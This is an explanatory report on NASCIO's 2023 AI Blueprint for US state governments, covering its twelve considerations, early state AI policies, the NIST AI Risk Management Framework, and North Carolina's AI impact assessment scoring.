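# NASCIO's AI Blueprint for US State Governments

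## State technology offices and AI before December 2023

*Your AI Blueprint* is a three-page guide to planning for artificial intelligence in US state government. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), which represents the people who run technology for the states, released it on December 12, 2023. It lists twelve voluntary "considerations" for a state's AI roadmap, the written plan by which a state adopts and governs AI in its own agencies. The Blueprint covers governments' own use of AI and has little to do with laws on what AI companies may sell. It is separate from the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" of October 2022.

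NASCIO wrote the blueprint for state chief information officers, who often have limited power over other agencies. By the time it came out in December 2023, several states had begun that year to issue their own AI rules.

### The state CIO and divided authority

A state chief information officer (state CIO) runs or coordinates technology for a state's executive branch, the departments that issue licenses, pay benefits and run prisons. The CIO's functions include strategic planning, contracting, cybersecurity, shared infrastructure and the oversight of large projects, according to *State Information Technology Governance Structure and Organizational Models* (2023) by NASCIO's executive director, Doug Robinson. CIO offices had a median budget of $132 million in NASCIO's *The 2023 State CIO Survey* (2023), which 49 CIOs answered that summer.

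State CIOs' authority over agencies varies widely. When Ed Toner became CIO of Nebraska, he asked colleagues around the country how they organized the work. His *Centralized vs Decentralized IT* (2016) describes two basic approaches: either a central organization provides every technology service, or each agency manages its own technology as an independent department. Robinson divides the range into six steps, from complete decentralization to a "unified" model in which the central office holds all the infrastructure and employs the whole technology workforce. In a federated state, which falls between these extremes, the CIO writes policy for all agencies, but they keep their autonomy.

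The division is partly historical. Government computing began as record-keeping in central facilities, and NASCIO recounts in an old history of the association that management of the technology spread through government along with the technology itself. Funding also keeps the division in place. Ninety percent of the states in the 2023 survey funded the CIO's office at least partly by billing agencies for services, and eight offices relied entirely on this billing. For about half of the respondents, federal money received through agencies made up more than a fifth of revenue. A central office funded this way is partly a supplier to agencies that have their own budgets and federal obligations.

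CIOs also differ in rank. In November 2023, Robinson counted 25 who reported to the governor as cabinet members, 26 who reported to the head of an agency and two who reported to a board. NASCIO attributes the variety to the CIO's authority, the state's finances, political will and the capacity to absorb change.

As a result, a central office may not know what AI the agencies are running. CIOs in the 2023 survey ranked agencies' use of "shadow IT", technology that the central office has not approved, as their second-greatest cybersecurity risk, behind ransomware. NASCIO's *Evolving Role of the State CIO as Change Leader* (2026) proposes an operating model with a clearer division of labor. The CIO is responsible for technology strategy and standards and authorizes the move from experiment to production, while agencies propose uses, join pilots and take over operation once a system scales. A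 decentralized state would struggle to adopt the model without first giving its CIO the power to refuse authorization.

### NASCIO and its earlier work on AI

NASCIO is a nonprofit association founded in 1969 that represents CIOs and technology managers from the states, the territories and the District of Columbia. It describes itself as a convener, connector and advocate. It has no regulatory power, so states don't have to follow its publications. Binding rules for state agencies come from legislatures, governors and those CIOs who have the authority to issue them.

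Companies, universities and nonprofits can also join. NASCIO's *Corporate Member Policy* encourages contact between CIOs and the corporate community under conduct rules, and a company that breaks them can lose its membership. Firms that sell technology to states therefore belong to the same association as their customers, which is fairly common among professional bodies. This shared membership is relevant when reading the AI studies that NASCIO produced with IBM, a vendor with its own public-sector business.

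NASCIO has written about AI since at least 2018. That year, in *Ready for Prime Time?*, Amy Glasscock, then a policy analyst at the association, told agencies to start with a defined problem, put their data in order, watch for bias and keep human oversight. She told CIOs that a roadmap could make the difference between a well-designed project and an ad hoc one, and noted that Illinois was already developing a roadmap. Her examples of the technology were modest, such as a Mississippi chatbot that could respond to about a hundred kinds of inquiry and Maryland traffic signals that would adjust to the flow of cars. Five years later, Glasscock was the contact for the Blueprint, which repeats her warning against looking for a problem that AI might solve.

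NASCIO then studied AI adoption with IBM and the Center for Digital Government, a research group. They surveyed officials in 45 states in August 2019, and NASCIO's *Delivering on Digital Government* (2019) called adoption "nascent" and said that immature data, thin privacy policies and a shortage of skilled staff were holding states back. The recommendations, as NASCIO summarized them, included a framework for adoption, an assessment of data, investment in outdated infrastructure and a preference for projects whose success a state could measure. Each recommendation has a counterpart in the Blueprint. The pandemic then gave states a reason to adopt AI faster. NASCIO's *Digital Government Rising* described the spread of chatbots during COVID-19, and NASCIO (2021) reported in October that 60 percent of respondents to a new survey had started to use digital assistants.

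In 2018, 58 percent of state CIOs named AI and machine learning as the emerging technology that would have the most impact within three to five years, up from 29 percent in 2017. But AI did not appear on NASCIO's annual list of CIO priorities until the end of 2023.

### Generative AI reaches state employees

A state needed a budget and a contract to get a chatbot for its licensing office, but generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request, was available through a web browser. NASCIO recalled in *Generating Opportunity* (2024) that most conversations at its 2023 midyear conference came back to generative AI. Free public tools had been available for only a few months and were already changing how people worked. NASCIO set up a Generative AI Working Group soon after the conference. One of the questions CIOs asked most often was what other states were doing.

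One CIO told NASCIO that employees were finding ways around their agency's block on most free generative AI sites, and other CIOs knew of staff who used the tools on personal devices. Utah's CIO, Alan Fuller, put the share of the state's employees using free tools at 60 to 70 percent. These accounts date from 2024, but CIOs were already discussing a similar problem in 2023. The accounts also suggest that some central offices knew little about how much employees used the tools. More than a quarter of the CIOs in NASCIO's 2024 survey said employees in their own organizations were not using generative AI in daily work, which NASCIO found hard to believe.

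In the 2023 survey, 53 percent of CIOs chose generative AI as the emerging technology likely to have the most impact, and another 20 percent chose other kinds of AI and machine learning. Two-thirds of CIOs had held office for less than two years, because 14 CIO positions changed hands in 2022 and 21 more in 2023 before the survey came out. CIOs who were new to the post and expected AI to have a large impact were an obvious audience for a short list of things to consider.

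### The first state orders and policies

State and local responses ranged from interim guidance for staff experiments in Boston and Seattle to a temporary ban in Maine, according to the trade magazine Government Technology. Governors began to act in late summer. The Blueprint links to five of their orders, and the National Governors Association's *State Resource List* (2024) gives the dates.

| State | Date in 2023 | Document | Main content |
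|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | August 23 | Executive Order 211 | Task force on the workforce and AI |
| Virginia | September 20 | Executive Directive 5 | Directive on the risks and opportunities of AI |
| Pennsylvania | September 20 | Executive Order 2023-19 | Governance of generative AI in state agencies |
| Oklahoma | September 25 | Executive Order 2023-24 | AI task force |
| New Jersey | October 10 | Executive Order 346 | AI task force, with an announcement of training for state employees |

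Three of the five set up task forces to get advice before making rules. Pennsylvania went further. In *Executive Order 2023-19* (2023), Governor Josh Shapiro created a twelve-member Generative AI Governing Board to review and recommend uses of the technology, and a working group to update the state's technology policies and provide training. The order's ten core values, as listed by the Governor's Office, include accuracy, privacy, transparency and "employee empowerment". The board planned its first meeting for the following week. A month after the signing, according to the Governor's Office's *Building on Governor Shapiro's Executive Order* (2023), the state had an initial generative AI policy, a website for employees' feedback and a partnership with Pennsylvania State University for expert advice to the board. Pennsylvania thus had a governing body, a policy and an outside partner before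 the Blueprint recommended such steps. In January 2024, the state launched a pilot with OpenAI for its own employees.

Policies on employees' use of generative AI came from the technology offices, and Kansas had one of the earliest. The State of Kansas' *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) took effect on July 31. Jeff Maxon, the interim chief information technology officer, addressed it to cabinet and non-cabinet agencies. It sets out acceptable use to protect the state's safety, privacy and intellectual property rights, and it covers all state business, including, as MeriTalk reported, writing software code and documents. Maxon's office drafted the policy, and Governor Laura Kelly directed executive branch agencies to adopt it, as the Kansas Governor's Office announced in *Kelly Administration Implements Forward-Thinking Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy*. A governor's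 backing can extend the reach of a CIO's rules where authority over technology is divided.

Washington's technology agency, WaTech, took a softer approach and adopted guidelines on August 8. Its *Interim Guidelines for Purposeful and Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes them as an initial framework meant to encourage responsible use. The Blueprint also links to policies from New Jersey, South Dakota and Utah. Route Fifty's *A good AI policy needs to consider these 12 factors* described the South Dakota, Utah and Kansas policies as attempts to make sure that employees used the technology ethically and in the right cases.

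NASCIO's selection leaves out some state actions that NGA lists, including a California executive order from September 2023, an Oregon order from November that established an AI advisory council, and a New Hampshire code of ethics from June. Some states had also started inventories of the AI systems their agencies use and what they use them for. Vermont's technology agency reported on one in December 2022, and a 2023 Connecticut law called for another. Because these actions predate the Blueprint, the fact that a state has a policy, task force or inventory does not by itself show that the Blueprint led to it.

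### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

States that wanted a fuller method than a list of considerations could use a federal framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) in January 2023. It is voluntary, and any organization that builds or uses AI can apply it. The framework has four functions. *Govern* covers the policies, responsibilities and habits that an organization needs before it can manage risk, and it runs through the other three. In *Map*, the organization identifies a system's risks by establishing what the system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect. In *Measure*, it analyzes, tests and tracks those risks. In *Manage*, it decides which to address first, assigns resources and acts. Several state plans had drawn on the framework, and on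 the White House's AI Bill of Rights document, by the time NGA's *Mitigating AI Risks in State Government* appeared. Familiarity with the framework was uneven, though. The January 2024 edition of the governors' resource list still pointed readers to NIST's August 2022 draft.

### The release of the Blueprint

The Blueprint makes a short case for having a roadmap and presents the twelve considerations in its first two pages. The third page links to the state orders and policies, to federal documents such as President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, and to local examples including Boston's guidelines. A CIO could use that page to learn some of what other states were doing.

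One day after the Blueprint's release, NASCIO published its list of CIO priorities for 2024, based on votes from 49 state and territory CIOs. *In Historic First, Digital Government Services Ties with Cyber* (2023) reported that AI had entered the top ten for the first time, at number three, behind cybersecurity and digital government services, which tied for first. The entry in *2024 State CIO Top 10 Priorities* (2024) combines AI with machine learning and robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive clerical steps. Robinson later said the jump surprised him, MeriTalk reported. NASCIO uses the annual vote to plan its working groups and publications. The Blueprint mentions AI's arrival on the list, so NASCIO knew the result when it finished the guide.

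Glasscock presented the Blueprint as a shift from excitement to administration. In the announcement, which Government Technology quoted in *NASCIO Resource Offers States 12 Key Considerations for AI*, she said, "our goal is that 2024 will be all about AI governance". The guide is dated December 2023, and NGA lists it under December 12, but some pages give 2024 as the year of publication. The file is in a January 2024 folder on NASCIO's website, and coverage continued into that month. StateTech published *NASCIO Releases 'AI Blueprint' for State Agencies* (2024) on January 9.

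## The twelve considerations and what each asks of a state

Ten of the Blueprint's twelve considerations are only two sentences long. NASCIO tells states to include all twelve in their AI roadmaps but seldom names the document that should result. The right-hand column below is therefore an interpretation, pairing each consideration with something a state could produce to satisfy it.

| No. | Consideration | What a state could produce |
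|---|---|---|
| 1 | Align AI with strategic goals | A business case for each project, tied to the state's IT strategic plan |
| 2 | Establish governance and oversight | A policy based on a recognized framework, with named approvers |
| 3 | Inventory existing AI | A register of systems and a procedure for updating it |
| 4 | Address data quality and sourcing | Data classification rules and a review of each system's data sources |
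| 5 | Work with stakeholders and industry | An advisory board's charter, and partnership agreements |
| 6 | Assess privacy and cybersecurity risks | Impact assessments for new systems |
| 7 | Assess infrastructure | A review of current technology and a list of upgrades |
| 8 | Create acquisition and development guidelines | Standard contract clauses and rules for in-house development |
| 9 | Identify use cases | A ranked list of proposed uses |
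| 10 | Expand workforce expertise | A training program, a hiring plan and a study of effects on jobs |
| 11 | Guide responsible use, ethics and transparency | A use policy for employees and notices for the public |
| 12 | Measure and communicate | Metrics with baselines, and regular reports to the legislature |

### Purpose: strategy and use cases (items 1 and 9)

Under item 1, NASCIO asks a state to work out how AI fits the goals of its IT strategic plan and to identify a business case before deployment. NASCIO warns states against looking for problems to use AI on, because AI will not solve every problem.

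In item 9, NASCIO comes close to encouraging that search by telling states to research possible uses by learning from other governments, organizations and "AI leaders". It reconciles the two items by telling states to concentrate on the uses closest to their strategic goals. A state that followed both could show a list of proposals, each tied to a goal, and presumably some it had rejected.

Later research supports the emphasis on planning. For *AI-Powered Procurement*, a joint project with NASCIO and the National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO), Dimand and Patrucco interviewed procurement chiefs, CIOs and vendors about AI in state purchasing. They list inadequate planning as a common pitfall in failed projects, because offices that did not understand their needs chose unsuitable tools.

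### Governance: oversight, an advisory board and rules for use (items 2, 5 and 11)

The Blueprint gives its most explicit rationale for item 2. NASCIO argues that a state without proper governance risks leaking data, violating privacy laws and losing citizens' trust. It recommends adopting an established framework and names three, including the NIST AI RMF. It does not explain what the "oversight processes" in the item's title involve. At a minimum, a state would need a policy that states who approves a system, who monitors it and who can shut it down.

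New York's experience suggests that referring agencies to a framework may not be enough. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited four agencies' use of AI. According to Route Fifty's *States explore uneven approaches to AI regulations* (2025), he found that the state's central AI policy lacked detailed guidance and referred agencies to federal guidelines for more. Each agency had to decide for itself what responsible use meant, which DiNapoli called a "major problem". Yet the policy seems to satisfy item 2 as NASCIO wrote it.

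For item 5, a state creates an advisory board or task force. NASCIO suggests these members:

- agency heads
- the chief information officer
- the chief privacy officer
- the chief information security officer
- the chief artificial intelligence officer
- the chief information accessibility officer
- the general counsel
- people with expertise in AI ethics

The list is open-ended, but it doesn't name a chief data officer or head of procurement, although data and purchasing each have an item. It also has nobody representing employees or the public. It includes a chief AI officer, but no item includes appointing one. Even where the post exists, it can't replace the board. StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) reports that Georgia's CIO, Shawnzia Thomas, had to correct her team's assumption that anything involving AI was the AI officer's responsibility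 alone. She said the work also needed the legal, cybersecurity, procurement and business teams.

Item 5 also encourages partnerships with industry for its expertise and innovation. A state could then take advice from companies that hope to sell to it under item 8. NASCIO does not raise this conflict of interest, so a careful state would have to address it in the board's charter.

A board's existence is also weak evidence of scrutiny. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analyzed the reports of 18 state AI committees and scored how fully each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas. On government services, benefits received 30 of a possible 36 points and risks received 21. The discussion of risks tended to be cursory and vague. Many of these committees studied AI in society at large, so they are only loosely comparable to a board that oversees agencies'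 own systems.

In item 11, NASCIO calls for guidelines on responsible use. It wants users of AI systems to know about the risks of discrimination and bias, and it wants transparency to foster trust among citizens. It is unclear whether "users" means the employees who operate a system or the residents who deal with it. A written policy and some training would cover employees, but residents would need something like a notice that AI played a part in a decision, or a way to reach a person. NGA reported that Washington State's AI Community of Practice had already recommended that chatbots offer a way to reach a person.

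### Knowing what is in use: the inventory (item 3)

Item 3 is to find out which AI tools a state's agencies use, "both knowingly and unknowingly". An agency may use AI unknowingly when a vendor's update adds a text generator or an assistant to a design program or database the agency has owned for years. Because the agency hasn't bought anything new, the change may never reach a procurement review.

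State registers include AI features built into other software. Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Systems and Software Use* has a separate entry for Magic Write, a text generator in the design program Canva. McSpaden's (2025) *Oregon Executive Branch*, a draft register covering 19 agencies, lists an AI assistant in Snowflake's data software. NASPO's *AI Sets Sail* describes the technology industry as sprinting to add AI features to every type of software.

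By 2026, some officials thought it had become pointless for buyers to ask the usual question of whether a product contained AI. At a panel that StateTech covered, Elizabeth Herman of JPMorgan Chase told governments to assume that every cloud service had AI in it. Maine's chief information security officer, Charles Rote, said that without a disclosure program, "9 times out of 10" a government does not know what its vendors are using.

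States can compile a satisfactory AI inventory in different ways. Mississippi used a survey. In April 2025, its technology department sent every state agency a spreadsheet with fields for the vendor, the type of AI, the project's status, the sensitivity of the data and the degree of human involvement in decisions. An agency without AI had to send a letter from its head confirming this. Collection lasted until October. Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services' *2025 Mississippi State Agency AI Inventory* (2025) has 243 records from 44 agencies, and about 90 percent of the projects use proprietary AI. The department warns that agencies may have under-reported and that the results are a snapshot.

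Maryland is legally required to keep an AI inventory and added it to existing routines. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Inventory* describes an annual inventory of software and an intake process for all new AI-enabled products, whether agencies buy or build them. The annual inventory also gives the state a chance to find AI added to existing software by an update, though possibly a year late.

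### Foundations: data, infrastructure and people (items 4, 7 and 10)

Under item 4, states should prioritize data governance and classification and check their data sources for bias. NASCIO wants AI to draw on the best data available. Classification sorts data by sensitivity so that employees know what they may put into a given tool. In Mississippi, 14 percent of the reported projects involved confidential data.

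Bad data can do serious harm when a system makes decisions about people. At an NGA webinar in December 2023, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology described an unemployment insurance fraud detection system that seems to have wrongly accused between 20,000 and 40,000 people because of a faulty correlation between data sets. The accused immediately lost their benefits and faced heavy fines. A state that met item 4 would have a record of where such a system's data came from and who tested the links between sources.

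For item 7, a state reviews its technology infrastructure and identifies what to improve, because old systems have often blocked states from adopting AI. The result would be an assessment with priorities and costs, although NASCIO mentions neither.

Under item 10, a state should find the expertise it already has, recruit staff and interns, work with local educational institutions, and train employees in law, ethics and policy as well as the technology. It should also assess positive and negative effects on the workforce. This is the only place in the Blueprint where NASCIO raises the possibility that AI could be bad for state employees, and the mention is brief.

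New Jersey's AI task force surveyed public employees about AI. Eighty-eight percent said they knew nothing or a little about it, and 73 percent wanted to learn how to use generative AI at work, according to StateTech's *State AI Roadmaps Must Mitigate Risks and Build Competent Workforces* (2025). In 2024, the state introduced free training for its workforce. A state can also use such a survey as a baseline to check later whether the training worked.

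All three foundations were still weak more than a year after the Blueprint. In *Generative AI in the States*, a presentation to a task force of state legislators, Robinson (2025) listed poor data quality, technical infrastructure, and gaps in skills and training among the obstacles to adopting generative AI.

### Risk and buying (items 6 and 8)

In item 6, the most softly worded of the twelve, NASCIO asks states to "consider performing" privacy and security impact assessments for new AI technologies. In these assessments, an agency records what data a system will handle, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the danger, ideally before the system goes live. NASCIO gives no separate reason for the item, but the leaks and privacy violations it warns of in item 2 are a reason to do them.

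AI also enters government through updates to existing products, as noted in item 3, but the word "new" in item 6, read literally, would exempt those updates from assessment. GovRAMP, which works with governments on the security of cloud products, has since found a way to close this gap. According to StateTech, when a vendor adds generative AI to the part of a product that handles government data, GovRAMP treats this as a significant change and notifies participating agencies. An agency could start a new assessment when it receives the notice.

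Item 8 covers AI that a state buys or builds. NASCIO asks for best practices on acquiring, developing and operating secure systems, and for new procurement language that addresses AI and accessibility. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, explains that ordinary procurement falls short because evaluators look at cost, the vendor's qualifications and compliance with existing rules, but may never ask whether the vendor tested for bias, whether the government can see the training data or how the model reaches a decision.

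A state would satisfy item 8 by turning such questions into contract terms. Georgia's contracts usually require vendors to disclose whether and how they use AI. Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* (2026) suggests asking who owns the data, whether the state can take the data with it if it leaves the vendor, and what updates will cost. It also recommends asking to see the product working in a similar state agency instead of in a demonstration.

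A clause that requires only an "off" setting for AI could leave a state unable to disable it in one agency while keeping it in another. GovRAMP's David Resler pointed out that some products have a single switch, while others let an administrator control AI separately for each agency.

### Results (item 12)

Last, NASCIO asks states to set clear metrics of progress and success and to report the outcomes to key stakeholders, legislators and other policymakers. It suggests no metrics. A useful metric would need a baseline from before deployment, such as the number of days an office took to issue a permit. Dimand and Patrucco go further for procurement, recommending regular audits and updates to the system when the audits show a need.

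Because the choice is open, a state could also count pilots launched or employees trained, which would measure activity but not whether any service had improved. The list of audiences also omits the public, despite the call for transparency in item 11.

### The Blueprint as a planning document

The trade press summarized the Blueprint without criticizing it, and two outlets treated the list as a sequence. Route Fifty presented the advisory board as something to create after finishing the first four items. Government Technology placed the infrastructure review before the procurement guidelines. NASCIO specified almost no order, apart from telling states to start with their strategic goals and make a business case before deployment. The list would work poorly as a series of steps, because a state would write its purchasing rules before identifying what it wanted to use AI for.

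The guide sets no deadlines and makes no official responsible for any item. It doesn't sort systems by risk, so the same advice applies to a tool that drafts emails and one that scores prisoners. It also doesn't name any uses a state should rule out or give a standard for judging whether a state has done enough.

At the NGA webinar, Reeve Givens recommended parts of a more demanding model, a draft federal memorandum that the White House budget office had released in November 2023. Under the draft, an agency first determines whether a system affects people's rights or safety. If it does, the agency must follow minimum practices, which include an impact assessment, testing in real conditions, independent evaluation and a threshold for human review. For systems that affect rights, the agency also tests for discrimination, consults the groups affected and notifies people when AI meaningfully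 influences a decision about them. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) adds the missing order by arranging states' progress in stages, beginning with leadership, capacity and infrastructure.

The absence of prohibited uses matters most for decisions about people. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* argues that too many leaders jump to the "how" of AI before deciding whether a system is appropriate at all. This criticism is of state leaders in general, but it also applies to the Blueprint. A business case can show that a system would save money without settling whether a state should let it help decide who loses benefits.

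There are good reasons to keep such a guide short. In the announcement quoted by Government Technology, Amy Glasscock of NASCIO said that the list was broad but that each state could adapt it to its own circumstances, and the guide ends on the same point. State laws, for example, differ. California's statute defines a high-risk system by its effect on matters such as housing, education, employment and criminal justice, but not others, such as taxes. A national risk scale might have conflicted with that definition.

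States also differ in size and central authority. California's technology department surveyed 182 agencies for its 2025 inventory, compared with 98 entities in Mississippi. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes a "federated governance model" in which each agency decided what to report. Advice that assumed a CIO had the power to approve every system would have been hard to apply there. NASCIO also could not have enforced a deadline.

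A state can claim to follow all twelve considerations while changing little. It could add a paragraph on AI to its strategic plan, convene a board that rarely meets, list only the systems that agencies choose to disclose, and report how many employees took an optional course. That state would be hard to distinguish, under the Blueprint's wording, from one that had withdrawn a harmful system after a review.

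California's and New York's inventories show how this can happen, although both states were following their own rules, not the Blueprint. CalMatters (2025) found that none of the nearly 200 state entities surveyed for California's first report disclosed a high-risk system. A year later, the state reported six in use. One was COMPAS, which the corrections department had used for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

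The second inventory was far more informative. For each system, it records the decision involved, the people affected, the alternatives, the data and the safeguards. According to the entry for another corrections tool, for example, prisoners with the highest risk score cannot join the state's community reentry programs.

New York's first inventory, published in December 2025, listed 19 programs from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reported that it left out the facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists blamed ambiguous guidance. The state asked agencies to list systems that directly affect the public, and agencies could reasonably disagree about whether that included an internal tool for flagging cases or ranking permit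 applications.

NASCIO's 2025 survey found that most states had taken an inventory of generative AI, according to Route Fifty's *Generative AI's state government use ticks up* (2025), but a count of inventories does not measure their quality. More detail in the Blueprint might not have helped much. California reported no high-risk systems even though it already had a definition in law. The department attributed the better result to closer evaluation of agencies' answers, including meetings where its staff questioned them about their systems. The oversight processes in item 2 could include such checks, but NASCIO does not ask for them.

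## How the Blueprint relates to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The Blueprint refers states to other organizations' work for much of the detail it leaves out. It mentions the NIST AI RMF twice. Item 2, on governance, calls it "crucial" to adopt established frameworks and gives the NIST framework, the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence and the European Union's AI Act as examples. Item 6, on privacy and cybersecurity, adds that the NIST framework "can be a useful tool". The Blueprint does not describe the framework or specify which parts of it states should use.

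### A method, a set of principles and a law

A state could not adopt all three examples in the same way. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary method for managing risk. The OECD Recommendation is a set of principles that the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development agreed on in 2019. It is not legally binding and is too general for an agency to use as a procedure for checking a system. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's.

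NASCIO called the EU AI Act established before it became law. EU negotiators had reached a provisional agreement only days before the Blueprint's release on December 12, 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its obligations were scheduled to apply later. It does not govern a US state agency that serves its own residents, although a state could borrow ideas from it.

Neither the Blueprint nor the NIST framework includes a list of banned uses of AI. NIST lets each organization set its own "risk tolerance", meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. A state that follows the framework would have to write down its tolerance, but it could set it very high.

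### The twelve items and NIST's four functions

NIST divides its four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome that an organization should reach. The *North Carolina State Government Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2024) reprints them all. Govern applies to the whole organization, while an agency can carry out Map, Measure and Manage separately for each system. Because the Blueprint mostly concerns the state as a whole, about half of its items fall under Govern. NASCIO did not match its items to NIST's functions, so the pairings below are an interpretation.

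| NIST function | Closest Blueprint items | Examples of what NIST adds |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 11 | Executives' responsibility for decisions about risk; procedures for retiring systems |
| Map | 1 and 9; parts of 4 and 6 | The limits of a system's knowledge; the likely cost of its errors |
| Measure | Parts of 4 and 6 | Tests in realistic conditions; monitoring after launch |
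| Manage | None directly | A decision on whether to proceed; plans for incidents and deactivation |

Several items in the Blueprint have close equivalents under NIST's Govern function, including an inventory of AI systems, staff training, and policies on the risks of other companies' software and data. NIST is more specific than NASCIO about accountability, because it expects an organization to document who is responsible for each part of risk management. The first outcome under Govern is that the organization understands and documents its legal obligations, whereas the only US laws the Blueprint mentions are privacy laws. That omission could create legal risk. According to the National Governors Association, Alexandra Reeve Givens said at its December 2023 webinar that most AI litigation had centered on due process or administrative procedure.

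NIST's framework also involves more people than the Blueprint does. The advisory board in item 5 consists of officials and ethics experts. Under NIST's framework, an organization also collects feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed a system, and consults affected communities where its risk tolerance calls for it.

Items 1 and 9 correspond to Map, in which an organization records a system's purpose and business value. NIST also has the organization examine the financial and other harm that errors could cause, and define how people will oversee the system. Under Manage, the organization considers workable alternatives that do not use AI, which gives a state a practical way to follow NASCIO's warning against looking for problems for AI to solve.

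Items 4 and 6 of the Blueprint overlap with both the Map and Measure functions of the NIST framework. NASCIO tells states to check data sources for bias, but a system can treat groups unequally even when its data looks sound. NIST therefore asks organizations to evaluate the fairness of the system itself, along with its security and privacy risks, and to document the results.

Item 12 has a similar name to NIST's Measure function but covers different things. NASCIO wants metrics for the progress and success of AI projects. Under Measure, an organization tests whether a system is trustworthy, starting with its most significant risks. A project that finishes on time and attracts many users can do well on NASCIO's metrics and still do badly under Measure.

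The largest gap between the Blueprint and the framework is in the Manage function. Under Manage, an organization ranks risks, decides whether a system should go ahead, and chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk. After launch, it monitors the system, responds to incidents, and deactivates the system if its results are inconsistent with its intended use. In item 8, NASCIO asks for guidelines on operating secure systems, but the Blueprint has no advice on what to do when a system goes wrong.

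The Blueprint also covers matters that NIST's framework largely leaves out. The framework has no clear counterpart to Item 7, on aging infrastructure, or to the advice to recruit interns and report to legislators. NASCIO wanted to help states adopt AI as well as control it. A state that used only NIST's framework would still need a plan for staff, equipment and political support.

### An example: a chatbot for unemployment benefits

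Suppose a state labor department wants to add a generative AI chatbot to its website to answer questions about unemployment benefits, such as who qualifies, how to file a weekly claim and how long people have to appeal a denial.

Under the Blueprint, the department would tie the project to a goal in the state's IT plan, such as shorter phone waits. It would consult the advisory board, add the chatbot to the inventory and make sure the chatbot used current, good-quality information. It would consider a privacy and security assessment, check that its systems could support the tool, and include terms on AI and accessibility in the vendor's contract. It would also train staff, tell users about the risk of bias and report results to the legislature.

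The department could do all of this and still launch a chatbot that gives some people the wrong deadline for an appeal. A language model writes by predicting the next word or part of a word, so it can produce a false statement that sounds as confident as a true one. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) calls this "confabulation" and says it is a particular concern in fields that require expertise or knowledge of context. Explaining benefit rules requires such knowledge, and a claimant who believed the wrong date could lose the chance to appeal.

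Under NIST's framework, the department would begin by limiting what the chatbot is used for. It might let the chatbot explain general rules but not tell people whether they qualify. It would also write down who is responsible for correcting a wrong answer and what could happen to a claimant who received one.

The department would next test the chatbot for errors. It could collect several hundred questions that claimants had asked and have benefits specialists who had not built the chatbot grade its answers. They would record serious errors separately from minor ones and compare results across languages. They would also ask questions the chatbot should not answer, to check that it declined and referred the person to an employee. NIST notes that an organization needs a baseline when AI replaces or assists human work, so the specialists could grade the call center's answers in the same way.

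The department would then decide whether to launch. NIST gives no acceptable error rate, so officials would have to choose one, preferably before seeing the results. They might accept occasional mistakes about office hours but none about deadlines.

The department would also need to name an official with the power to switch off the chatbot, set the conditions for doing so, and keep enough phone staff to take over. After launch, it would check samples of conversations, repeat the tests when the vendor changed the model or the legislature changed the rules, and give claimants a way to report errors. If the chatbot gave a wrong deadline, the department would try to tell the people affected.

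This testing and monitoring takes money and staff time. NIST lets organizations match the effort to the risk, so the department could do much less for a tool that only helped its employees draft internal emails.

### How states use the framework

About 75 percent of respondents to NASCIO's 2026 survey of state AI officers named the NIST AI RMF as a governance model, more than named any other. The survey covered 33 states and territories, according to *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The 75 percent figure shows how widely states refer to the framework, but not how thoroughly they apply it. A policy can refer agencies to federal guidelines and still give them little practical direction, as the New York audit showed.

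In August 2024, North Carolina's Department of Information Technology (NCDIT) ruled that agencies "must use" the NIST AI RMF to assess risks before deployment and continually afterward. The state exempts basic features of common products, such as predictive text in a word processor. It took its seven principles mainly from sources other than the RMF, including the White House's AI Bill of Rights document and privacy principles it had adopted in 2022. Its list of further reading includes several NIST publications and a Microsoft paper, but not NASCIO's Blueprint.

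North Carolina then assigned the work to groups that Governor Josh Stein created in 2025: an AI Leadership Council, an AI Accelerator within the state's Department of Information Technology (NCDIT) and an AI Oversight Team in each agency, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

Agencies received a standard form in February 2026. NCDIT's *Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* (2026) does not mention NIST by name, but its four sections follow the order of NIST's functions:

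- **Governance and accountability:** the agency names the system's owner and any review board, lists the laws that apply and states its risk tolerance.
- **System and data mapping:** it describes the system's purpose, data and possible unintended uses, and explains why it rejected other approaches.
- **Testing and evaluation:** it reports tests for fairness, safety and reliability, and the environmental impact if known.
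- **Mitigation and monitoring:** it explains how it will reduce risks, watch the system's performance and decide when to reassess it.

The agency sends the form to the state's privacy office for scoring, and the form has spaces for the signatures of privacy, security and records officials. A score of 20 or lower means "not approved", 21 to 35 means approval with mitigations, and 36 or higher means approval. This gives North Carolina a definite decision point, which NASCIO did not ask for.

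The scoring has problems. The four sections are worth up to 10 points each, but the scale runs to 50. Points also depend heavily on how well an agency has documented its work. The office separately rates a system's potential impact, the sensitivity of its data and its importance to public services, and a "high" rating on any of these makes the overall risk high. The form has no rule for combining this rating with the score. An unemployment chatbot could be rated high-risk because of its importance to the public, yet be approved because thorough paperwork gave it a score that counts as "low" risk.

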